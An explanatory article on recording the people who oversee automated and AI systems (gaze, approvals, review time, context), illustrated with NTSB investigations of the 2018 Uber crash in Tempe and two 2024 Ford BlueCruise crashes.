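# Recording the people who oversee AI systems: attention, approvals and review time as evidence after failures

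## What it means to record an AI system's overseer

An AI system's overseer is a person given the task of watching, checking, approving or overriding what the system does. Examples include a driver who supervises a car that steers itself, a doctor who signs off a diagnosis that software proposed, and a programmer who approves the commands of a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software with little help. An overseer record is any stored data on the overseer's conduct, such as where they looked, which alerts reached them, what they approved and how long they took over it.

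Such records matter most after a failure, when an investigator has to work out whether the overseer missed something a careful person would have caught, or whether nobody in that position could have caught it. People tend to answer this question too early. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, gave an example on the institute's podcast *The Human Interface* in February 2026. After two Boeing aircraft crashed, people first blamed the pilots, until it became clear that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down.

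Responsibility for a failure can also be shared. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, recounts how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

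*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's job into parts that an investigator could check one by one. The relevant information has to reach the overseer, who has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to step in, and a remedy that still works in the time left. A failure at any of these five points can look the same from outside, because all an observer sees is a person sitting in front of the system and doing nothing.

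### Why people monitor automation poorly

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) dates the research to 1943, when Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. His laboratory subjects watched or listened for occasional targets and detected fewer of them as the session went on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of some 75 years of this work, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

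*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (2020) cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes of a monotonous task. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (2021) notes that people miss rare targets more often than frequent ones, and that the difference grows the longer they do the task. Overseeing an AI system that works well is this kind of task, since most of the time there is nothing to catch.

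Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, go further and argue that perfect vigilance is impossible for anyone, whatever their expertise or motivation. They cite research showing that lifeguards' ability to spot a drowning person dropped significantly within ten minutes of continuous watching, regardless of experience. If they are right, no employer can reasonably demand unbroken attention for a whole shift, but that doesn't excuse deliberate inattention, such as reading a novel on duty.

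Automation bias is a separate problem that can affect even people who are wide awake. It is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of alerts, instead of checking for oneself. Green distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows the system's advice against contrary evidence. Experience with a reliable system strengthens the bias. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) reports that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Green reports that training reduces the bias somewhat but does not eliminate it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier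 (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, object that this focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. Mackworth failed to improve anyone's watchkeeping by urging them on, which gives some reason to share their doubt.

### Four kinds of record

**Attention.** Many cars now offer partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. A driver monitoring system, usually a camera facing the driver and software, estimates whether the driver is attentive and issues warnings. The sensors measure the direction of the eyes and head, or the driver's posture, and whether the driver took in what was in front of them has to be inferred. Klein and Feltmate point out that people can stop attending to a task by looking away or by thinking about something else, and a gaze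 record can only show that they looked away.

A list of missed signals similarly doesn't show why they were missed. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such tasks, detections can fall for two reasons. The first is lower sensitivity, which means the observer is less able to tell targets from non-targets. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the distributions of impressions that targets and non-targets produce, divided by their standard deviation. The second reason is a stricter criterion, which means the observer wants more evidence before reporting a target. Klein and Feltmate add that the observer may have stopped attending for a while. Such a lapse lowers both correct detections and false alarms, and is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

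**Actions.** An approval log lists each request put to a person, what they answered and when. An override is a human decision to go against a system's output, warning or limit. These records show what the overseer decided, but a click on "approve" looks the same whether the person studied the request carefully or not at all. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a more detailed override record, which would help a little. It would keep the original version, the exact changes, the result, the reviewer's name, the reason and a timestamp. Of all these records, the stated reason comes closest to showing the overseer's judgment, but people can write reasons after the fact.

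Dwell time is how long an item was open in front of a reviewer before they decided. It can show that the reviewer did not read the item, but not that they did. If a document takes five minutes to read and the reviewer closed it after three seconds, they did not read it. If it stayed open for ten minutes, they may have studied it or been away from their desk.

The last kind of record, **context**, preserves what the overseer had to go on: the contents of the screen, the alerts, the length of the queue and the state of the machine. An event data recorder, a device in a vehicle that saves a short stretch of data around a crash, holds some of this. Context records establish what the system displayed, but not what the overseer noticed. The other records are hard to interpret without them. For example, no one can tell from an approval log alone whether a reviewer ignored the crucial fact or never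 received it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such agents, lists missing context and inaccessible logs among the faults that leave approvals based on incomplete information. It recommends following a proposed action from start to finish to check whether the reviewer receives the evidence and whether a rejection blocks every path. The writer's own approval queue failed this audit.

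### Three uses for the same data

An organisation can use these data to warn the overseer in real time, to reconstruct a failure afterwards, or to judge a person's performance over months. A live warning needs only the last few seconds of data, which the device can then delete. Mackworth's success with feedback gives some support to live warnings, but his subjects were told how they were performing, whereas a gaze alarm responds only to where the eyes point.

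Reconstructing a failure requires stored records, access to them, and someone who can understand them. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, note that auditing logs for past errors only helps if the audit can identify what happened. A second reviewer may catch what a tired colleague overlooked, but further review doesn't help if nobody understands that type of failure. Passi and Singh (2026), who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, recommend in *The Oversight Fallacy* that organisations using agents require independent review and access to the records relevant to an incident.

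Judging performance takes the most data, usually with names attached, and it can make the data less useful for the other two purposes. A reviewer who knows that dwell time counts in an appraisal has a reason to leave items open while doing something else. This is gaming, which means satisfying a measure without doing what it stands for. Investigators can then learn little from the recorded times after an accident. Fear of punishment also discourages people from reporting their own mistakes, which is why some industries practise just culture, which protects people from punishment for honest mistakes but not for recklessness.

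### The case for recording

Without records, outsiders can hardly tell real oversight from nominal oversight, because the job description is the same for both. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes substantive review, which questions the evidence and reasoning, from ceremonial sign-off. It finds repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the system writes fluently enough.

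An approval log can show the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked code review at a company that was pushing for more output with AI. The share of code changes on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed near 50%. Reviews with comments therefore fell from roughly 44% of human reviews to roughly 30%. An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since good code may need no comment, but a shift of that size is worth investigating.

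*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build and test software, proposes sharper indicators. One compares a reviewer's override rate with the system's measured error rate. If a system gets 2% of 5,000 decisions wrong, a reviewer who has never overridden it has let about 100 errors through. Another compares the median review time with the time available for a decision.

Frequent overriding is much weaker evidence of good oversight than never overriding is of poor oversight. A reviewer could override a hundred decisions that were all correct, and Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently override algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which inflates detention rates. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends pairing correction rates with a qualitative review of individual cases.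 Seeded tests avoid this problem because the organisation places items it already knows are bad among the real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch.

Records can also protect overseers who objected to an action, or who approved it because the screen left out a crucial fact, when their employer looks for someone to blame. A pattern across many overseers is usually better evidence about the system than about any one of them. CHAP includes an optional flag for whether a reviewer refined the system's decision or replaced it with a different one. Frequent refinements suggest that the system's decisions are sound but badly expressed, while frequent replacements suggest that the decisions themselves are poor.

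Laux uses political theory to make the case for checking on overseers. He argues for institutionalised distrust, meaning rules that assume overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and that guard against both. Democracies routinely use such rules. A jury has twelve members partly because any one of them might be corruptible, and this precaution gives people better grounds for trusting the verdict. For AI, Laux wants organisations to test whether their overseers can do the job and to publish the results. On the podcast he described the cheap alternative, in which a company hands the overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and ticks a box marked "instructed". He said the company would have to test the overseer afterwards to learn whether the instructions worked, and conceded that such testing is slow and costly.

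### The case against

Green doubts that better checks on overseers would solve the main problem. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input, which none of them defined precisely. He concluded that most research shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies depend on, though he also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His second objection, which would apply even if overseers were excellent, is that a policy of human oversight gives agencies false security in adopting bad algorithms and shifts responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to frontline staff who had little say in it.

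An overseer record could make that shift easier. It documents second by second what the person at the end of the chain did, while there may be no comparable record of the meeting where managers set the staffing level or the quota. Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents can become "moral crumple zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for humans who take the blame when a system they barely controlled fails.

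Recording also threatens privacy. A camera installed to detect inattention also captures illness, grief and private conversation, and a recording of a reviewer's screen may contain a patient's file. Agencies can also game the records, and some official guidance gives them a reason to. According to Green, European and British regulators have warned that a decision should count as solely automated if humans agree with the algorithm too often. An agency could avoid that classification by having its staff disagree at random.

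Green still wants records. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to show that people can oversee it. Afterwards, he wants them to keep tracking overrides, for example to check for racial disparities. Laux also wants evidence of how overseers perform. They disagree mainly about what good evidence could achieve. Laux expects well-designed checks to make human oversight more trustworthy, but Green fears that even effective oversight would lend legitimacy to systems that governments should not be using.

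Which view is closer to the truth depends a good deal on what happens to the records in practice. Four questions help to determine this. What did the record show about the overseer's conduct? What did it miss or get wrong? Who controlled it, and could therefore search, withhold or delete it? What changed afterwards, and did anyone become safer, or did people only use the record to assign blame?

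## Uber's test car in Tempe: video of an inattentive operator

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the driving system and installed it in a Volvo XC90. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it, and a camera facing her recorded where she looked.

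The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign legal fault. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data, the video, phone records and interviews.

### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The system predicted an object's path partly from its type, so it had to classify her. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would keep moving along that lane, and it treated an object of unknown type as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not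 detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies it as unknown and stationary | |
| 4.2 | Reclassifies it as a vehicle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies it as a bicycle | |
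| 1.5 | Reclassifies it as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies it as a bicycle in the car's path and holds off braking | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Two of Uber's design decisions explain why the car did not brake hard. The first was a delay intended to deal with false alarms. If avoiding a collision required harder or more abrupt braking than Uber's limits allowed, the system waited one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked as hard as the limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, although hard braking would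 have made the impact less severe.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

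That left Vasquez to handle emergencies. Uber's rules required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over to avoid a collision. She also had to note unusual events on a tablet. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Mackworth's subjects did poorly on this kind of monotonous watch.

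### What the recordings established

The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads before the crash, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Her longest glance of the trip, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash.

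The NTSB also concluded that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, depending on when she came to their attention. When the radar detected her, the car was still coming out of a curve, where drivers tend to look along their own lane, so even an attentive driver might not have noticed her until 3.9 seconds before impact. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, and Vasquez looked up about one second before impact.

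Some critics think this comparison is unfair to her. Visual Expert, a website that analyses the crash, argues that people who supervise automation perform much worse than people who drive, and that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own discussion of this problem. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably respond instantly. These objections would carry more weight if Vasquez had been watching the road and reacted slowly, but she looked away for 26.5 seconds, which the NTSB called deliberate. The NTSB also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Both descriptions can be true, because she chose to look down and 73 completed trips had probably made that choice seem safe.

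The camera could not show what Vasquez was looking at. Before the drive, it filmed her putting a phone in the bottom of the console, where the camera could not see it. The streaming provider's records show that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58. Vasquez told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log shows no input from her during the last 19 minutes.

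Her lawyers later gave a different account, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. The video doesn't establish which phone she was looking at, and the streaming record shows what her personal phone played but not whether she watched it. She was not watching the road on either account, but reading work messages would have given her a better argument that Uber shared the blame.

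The video of the road was also misleading. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that even an alert driver had almost no time to react and seems to support Vasquez's statement to police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, police placed an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle near the site and drove the same car slowly towards her. The driver could see her from 637 feet away. NTSB investigators who visited the site also found it much brighter than it looked in the video.

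Most of this evidence came from Uber, which gave the NTSB comprehensive data on the trip. Volvo's modules had recorded much of the same information about the car's movement, so investigators could check Uber's figures against Volvo's. The tablet log and the video of Vasquez came only from Uber's equipment.

### Footage that Uber rarely reviewed

Uber could have watched its operators on video well before the crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the inward-facing camera as a device for monitoring the operator. Vasquez very likely knew it was there, since Uber required operators to check the dashboard cameras before each trip, but she still took her eyes off the road.

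Uber told investigators that managers checked footage at random to see whether operators followed its rules. It conceded that these checks were infrequent and that most followed a report of a possible violation, so most were not random. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber could not supply logs showing whether or when it had checked for phone use.

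Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers' checks identified 18 operators who had broken Uber's phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, although the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes a policy of dismissing operators for any handling of a phone while operating a test car. The 18 cases don't show how common phone use was, because Uber recorded a check only if it found a violation. Eighteen violations in 50 checks would be much more worrying than 18 in 5,000.

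The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had examined footage of Vasquez before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. It isn't certain a review would have caught her, because the NTSB analysed her glances only on the final trip. That trip is better evidence for a live warning, since an alarm set to sound after a few seconds of looking away would have gone off during the 26.5-second glance, long before the car reached Herzberg.

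Uber had also removed the second operator, who was best placed to notice if the first stopped watching the road. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars, and argued that the new tablet made recording events easy enough for one person. The NTSB objected that a second operator could spot hazards and remind the first of their duties, and that a lone operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

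The change probably weakened the video checks as well. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, and its managers mostly looked at footage after such a report. An operator working alone usually had no colleague in the car to report them. Uber would have needed to review more footage to make up for this, but the NTSB found that it rarely reviewed any.

### Who took the blame

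The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against complacency, and it attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and it applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of self-driving car testing.

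Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a statement attached to the report that Uber had dropped the second operator because testing was going well. He accused the managers of automation complacency, the same failing as the operator's.

Prosecutors had already cleared Uber by then. The local prosecutor's office in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019) concluded in a one-page letter dated 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. She also warned that the video of the collision probably did not depict events accurately, and recommended that an expert determine what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal (2019).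 The NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture in November, eight months after Polk's decision.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction is a felony that the court can reduce to a misdemeanour if she completes probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that a crash had been inevitable and that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided which phone she had been looking at or how much Uber's decisions excused her.

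### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash, although Elish posted a first version of the paper in 2016, two years before the crash. A moral crumple zone protects a technological system by shifting the blame to a person who had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, and the instrument they relied on instead gave false readings. News coverage still focused on human error.

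Vasquez had more control than those operators. The driving system gave her no useful warning, but she could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen, and touching the brake would have put her in charge of the car immediately. She had no say in the earlier decisions about whether Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, how long Uber's system waited before braking, whether a colleague sat beside her or whether anyone reviewed the footage. Several of these decisions could have changed the outcome even with her looking at a phone, as Volvo's simulations suggest.

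The criminal case fits Elish's account better, since it punished only Vasquez, although several of the NTSB's contributing causes were decisions by her employer. Uber did settle with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended its right to test in the state. On balance, Vasquez was seriously at fault, but she also bore more of the legal blame than her share of the causes justified. Elish's term describes that excess blame well, as long as it isn't taken to mean that she was merely a scapegoat.

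The same recording supported both the case against Vasquez and the NTSB's finding against Uber. It showed that she had looked away from the road for a third of the trip, and that Uber could have monitored its operators, which made its failure to do so harder to excuse. Investigators could time Vasquez's glances to a fraction of a second, but Uber had no log of the checks its managers had made or skipped. A company that films its overseers should therefore also record who reviewed which footage and when, so that investigators can examine the managers' conduct as closely as the operator's.

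### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and had each operator sign the phone policy. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. The system sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video and decided whether to act. Uber described the system as a coaching tool.

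This system addresses both weaknesses of the old one by warning the operator immediately and sending the footage to a supervisor without anyone having to report a colleague. It still depends on software to detect inattention correctly, and the NTSB later investigated crashes of Ford cars in which the gaze log had recorded distracted drivers as attentive.

Pennsylvania issued guidance in July 2018 that asks companies testing above 25 mph to use two operators or give a single operator extra training. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance. Arizona had not changed its requirements when the NTSB issued its report, and the NTSB recommended that the state require companies to submit a plan for managing operator inattention before they test.

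The NTSB concluded only that live monitoring and the second operator "begin" to address the failures of oversight. It reported no figures on how often operators looked away before and after the change. Uber simulated the crash with its new software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, but it reported no similar estimate for the cameras. A lower crash rate would not have isolated the cameras' effect, because Uber had changed the speed, the route, the software and the number of operators at the same time. Studies of other fleets that combined video monitoring with coaching provide better evidence of whether such monitoring works.

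## Ford BlueCruise crashes: a gaze log that read distraction as attention

Uber's camera stored video for managers to watch later, but the driver monitoring systems in many newer cars mostly store ratings of whether the driver was paying attention. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) investigates two crashes in early 2024 that showed how misleading those ratings can be. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, at more than 70 mph at night when it hit a stationary vehicle. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, and three people died. The monitoring system had rated both drivers attentive for the last five seconds before impact.

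### How BlueCruise monitors the driver

Earlier partial automation systems judged attention by measuring torque, the twisting force that a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. But a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, and some drivers attach a weight to the wheel to imitate a hand. Even without such tricks, the sensor often detected very little torque. The NTSB recalls that before a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car's automation was active for 37 minutes and detected torque for a total of 25 seconds.

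BlueCruise adds a driver-facing camera on top of the steering column. The system has a hands-required mode, which checks both steering torque and gaze, and a hands-free mode, which relies on gaze alone once the driver has switched it on. That mode works at up to 80 mph on highways that Ford has mapped and approved. Both cars were in hands-free mode when they crashed.

Software estimates where the driver's eyes and head are pointing and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel, the infotainment console in the middle of the dashboard, a side window or a footwell. It classes the driver as attentive only when the assigned zone is the windscreen.

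If the driver looks away from the windscreen for five continuous seconds, the system shows a warning in the instrument cluster and sounds a chime. But if the driver is already looking at the instrument cluster, the system first shows the warning silently and adds the chime three seconds later. A driver who still doesn't look up gets a continuous sound and an alert they can feel. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

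The timer's weak point is that it resets to zero whenever the system detects the driver's gaze on the road, even for 0.2 seconds. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for an hour, watching the road 4% of the time without getting an alert. Ford told the NTSB that the system sometimes requires a longer look at the road, for example after it alerts a driver who was looking at the floor, but that this is unusual.

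### San Antonio: one second in five on the road

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford out of San Antonio, Texas, on Interstate 10, following directions on the console to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane ahead. The NTSB could not establish why, although the Honda's driver was heavily drunk. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another motorist had come upon the Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver.

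The car's driver monitoring module saved the Ford driver's gaze five times a second for the last five seconds. The distances below assume that the car held a steady 74.7 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda when he began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Console | 1.4 seconds | 550 feet |
| 3.6 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 395 feet |
| 3.2 | Console | 1.6 seconds | 350 feet |
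| 1.6 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 175 feet |
| 1.2 | Console | 1.0 seconds | 130 feet |
| 0.2 | Road | 0.2 seconds | 20 feet |

He spent four of the five seconds looking at the console, but the software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and issued no alert. It was following Ford's rule, since his longest look away lasted 1.6 seconds and each glance at the road reset the timer. Each look away was shorter than the two-second maximum that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, recommends for a single glance at an in-car device. The danger came from looking away repeatedly, which Ford's system did not measure.

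The NTSB's factual section lists a combined maximum of 0.4 seconds for the three glances at the road, but its analysis lists one second. The analysis is almost certainly right, because its six durations add up to the full five seconds and because, with five readings a second, three separate glances would total at least 0.6 seconds. The 0.4-second figure is probably the length of the longest single glance.

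Glances this short are often too short to spot something unexpected. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. In a driving simulator, people who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard. This driver looked up from his second glance at the console 1.6 seconds before the crash.

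His distraction had started earlier. A separate log of alerts, which the car had sent to Ford, recorded warning chimes 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each meant that he had looked away continuously for five seconds, or for eight if he had been looking at the instrument cluster, but the log does not show which. The alerts therefore account for 10 to 16 seconds. The NTSB added the four seconds from the gaze log and estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

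That estimate is slightly too high for the period it describes, though the driver was badly distracted either way. The first alert came 29 seconds before impact, so only one second of the look that triggered it fell within the last 30 seconds. The data show that he looked away for 14 to 20 seconds of roughly the last 35, and for 10 to 13 seconds of the last 30. The true figures may be higher, because these sums leave out any shorter glances between the alerts.

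The driver must have looked up after the second alert, because the system did not move on to its more urgent warnings. Within three seconds, he was looking at the console again.

### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and another motorist had stopped his Hyundai Elantra behind it to help. Her car hit the Elantra, and both men died. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit. A blood test also found cannabis.

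The gaze log recorded the driver's eyes on "Front Windshield" for all of the last five seconds, and the system rated her attentive with high confidence. The camera also saved one photograph, taken two seconds before impact. It showed her sitting upright with her eyes open and facing forward, but she was holding a dark object in her left hand, near the top of the steering wheel. The object had a straight edge and curved corners and looked like a phone.

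Investigators tested whether the system would classify a driver looking at a phone in that position as attentive. In November 2024, at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, they put a test driver in a stationary Mach-E of the same model year. They adjusted the steering column and the driver's face, shoulders and hands until the camera's view matched the crash photograph. Ford made the monitoring system behave as if BlueCruise were on and connected a screen that showed the system's classifications live.

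The driver then looked at a series of targets, first with no phone and then while holding one horizontally or vertically. The targets included markers on the windscreen, markers just below it and the phone itself. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". With no phone, it classified a look at the top of the steering wheel as "Instruments". It also classified looks just below the windscreen correctly, except in one case with the phone held horizontally, when it alternated between the two zones.

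The error occurs because the camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it can't detect an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The software works out which way the eyes are pointing but doesn't account for anything in the way.

The test used one driver, three inches taller than the woman in the crash, and could not show what the woman had been looking at. Phone records ruled out a call or text at the time, but police could not download the phone's data to check for other uses. She might also have been watching the road and failed to react because of alcohol. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using the phone, and was more confident that the system would have let her do so without an alert. An earlier alert, 26 seconds before impact, does confirm that she had recently looked away for at least five seconds.

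### Observations and verdicts

A driver monitoring system classifies a driver as attentive or inattentive in several steps, and each can introduce an error. The camera takes pictures, and the software estimates the direction of the driver's eyes, assigns that direction to a zone, and applies a rule. In San Antonio, the zones were accurate but the rule was bad. In Philadelphia, the system may have estimated the direction of the driver's eyes correctly, but the label "Front Windshield" made it seem that she could see the road.

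Investigators need the raw observations to check the system's verdict on whether a driver was attentive. If the cars had saved only the verdicts, both drivers would have appeared attentive, and their failure to notice stationary vehicles would have seemed inexplicable. The San Antonio driver told Ford's representatives that "he was definitely paying attention to the road", and the verdict would have supported him. Without a record of the glances, investigators could not have shown that 0.2 seconds was too short for a reset.

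Investigators also need the software's rating of the driver, because it explains what the car did. Nobody could tell from the glances alone why the San Antonio car had stayed silent. Its monitoring might have broken down, an alert might have failed to sound, or the software might have rated the driver attentive. The saved rating and its confidence level pointed to the last explanation. That matters for assigning responsibility, because a driver who ignores an alarm is in a different position from one whose car never sounded it. Even with the rating, investigators had to know Ford's rule to understand that "attentive" meant only that the driver had not looked away for five seconds. A useful record should therefore identify the software version that produced the rating.

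Raw observations can mislead too. The photograph from San Antonio, also taken two seconds before impact, shows the driver with his left eye apparently closed and his right eye half open. On its own, it might suggest he was falling asleep. But the gaze log recorded him looking at the console at that moment, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. The log helped to explain the photograph here, unlike in Philadelphia, where the photograph cast doubt on the log.

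### What the recorders missed

The cars had several recorders and also sent some data wirelessly to Ford (telematics). The NTSB recovered different details of each crash from these sources.

| Source | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring module | Gaze for the last 5 seconds and one photograph | The same |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing | The last 2 seconds of sensor data and small images of the road |
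| Airbag module | Speed, braking and steering for the last 5 seconds | The same |
| Continuous telematics | Ended 5½ minutes before impact | Nothing from the trip |
| Telematics on alerts | Two alerts; last entry 6 seconds before impact | One alert; last entry 23 seconds before impact |

The BlueCruise module should have recorded whether the San Antonio car's sensors detected the Honda, but it didn't. Ford suggested that the crash had cut the module's power, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB never found out why the data was missing. In Philadelphia the module worked but recorded only two seconds of data. Another car just ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary vehicles and may have hidden them until late. The NTSB couldn't tell from the data when that car changed lanes, so it couldn't determine how long the Ford's driver had a clear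 view. The lack of data may have hurt the driver, because a late view would have partly excused her.

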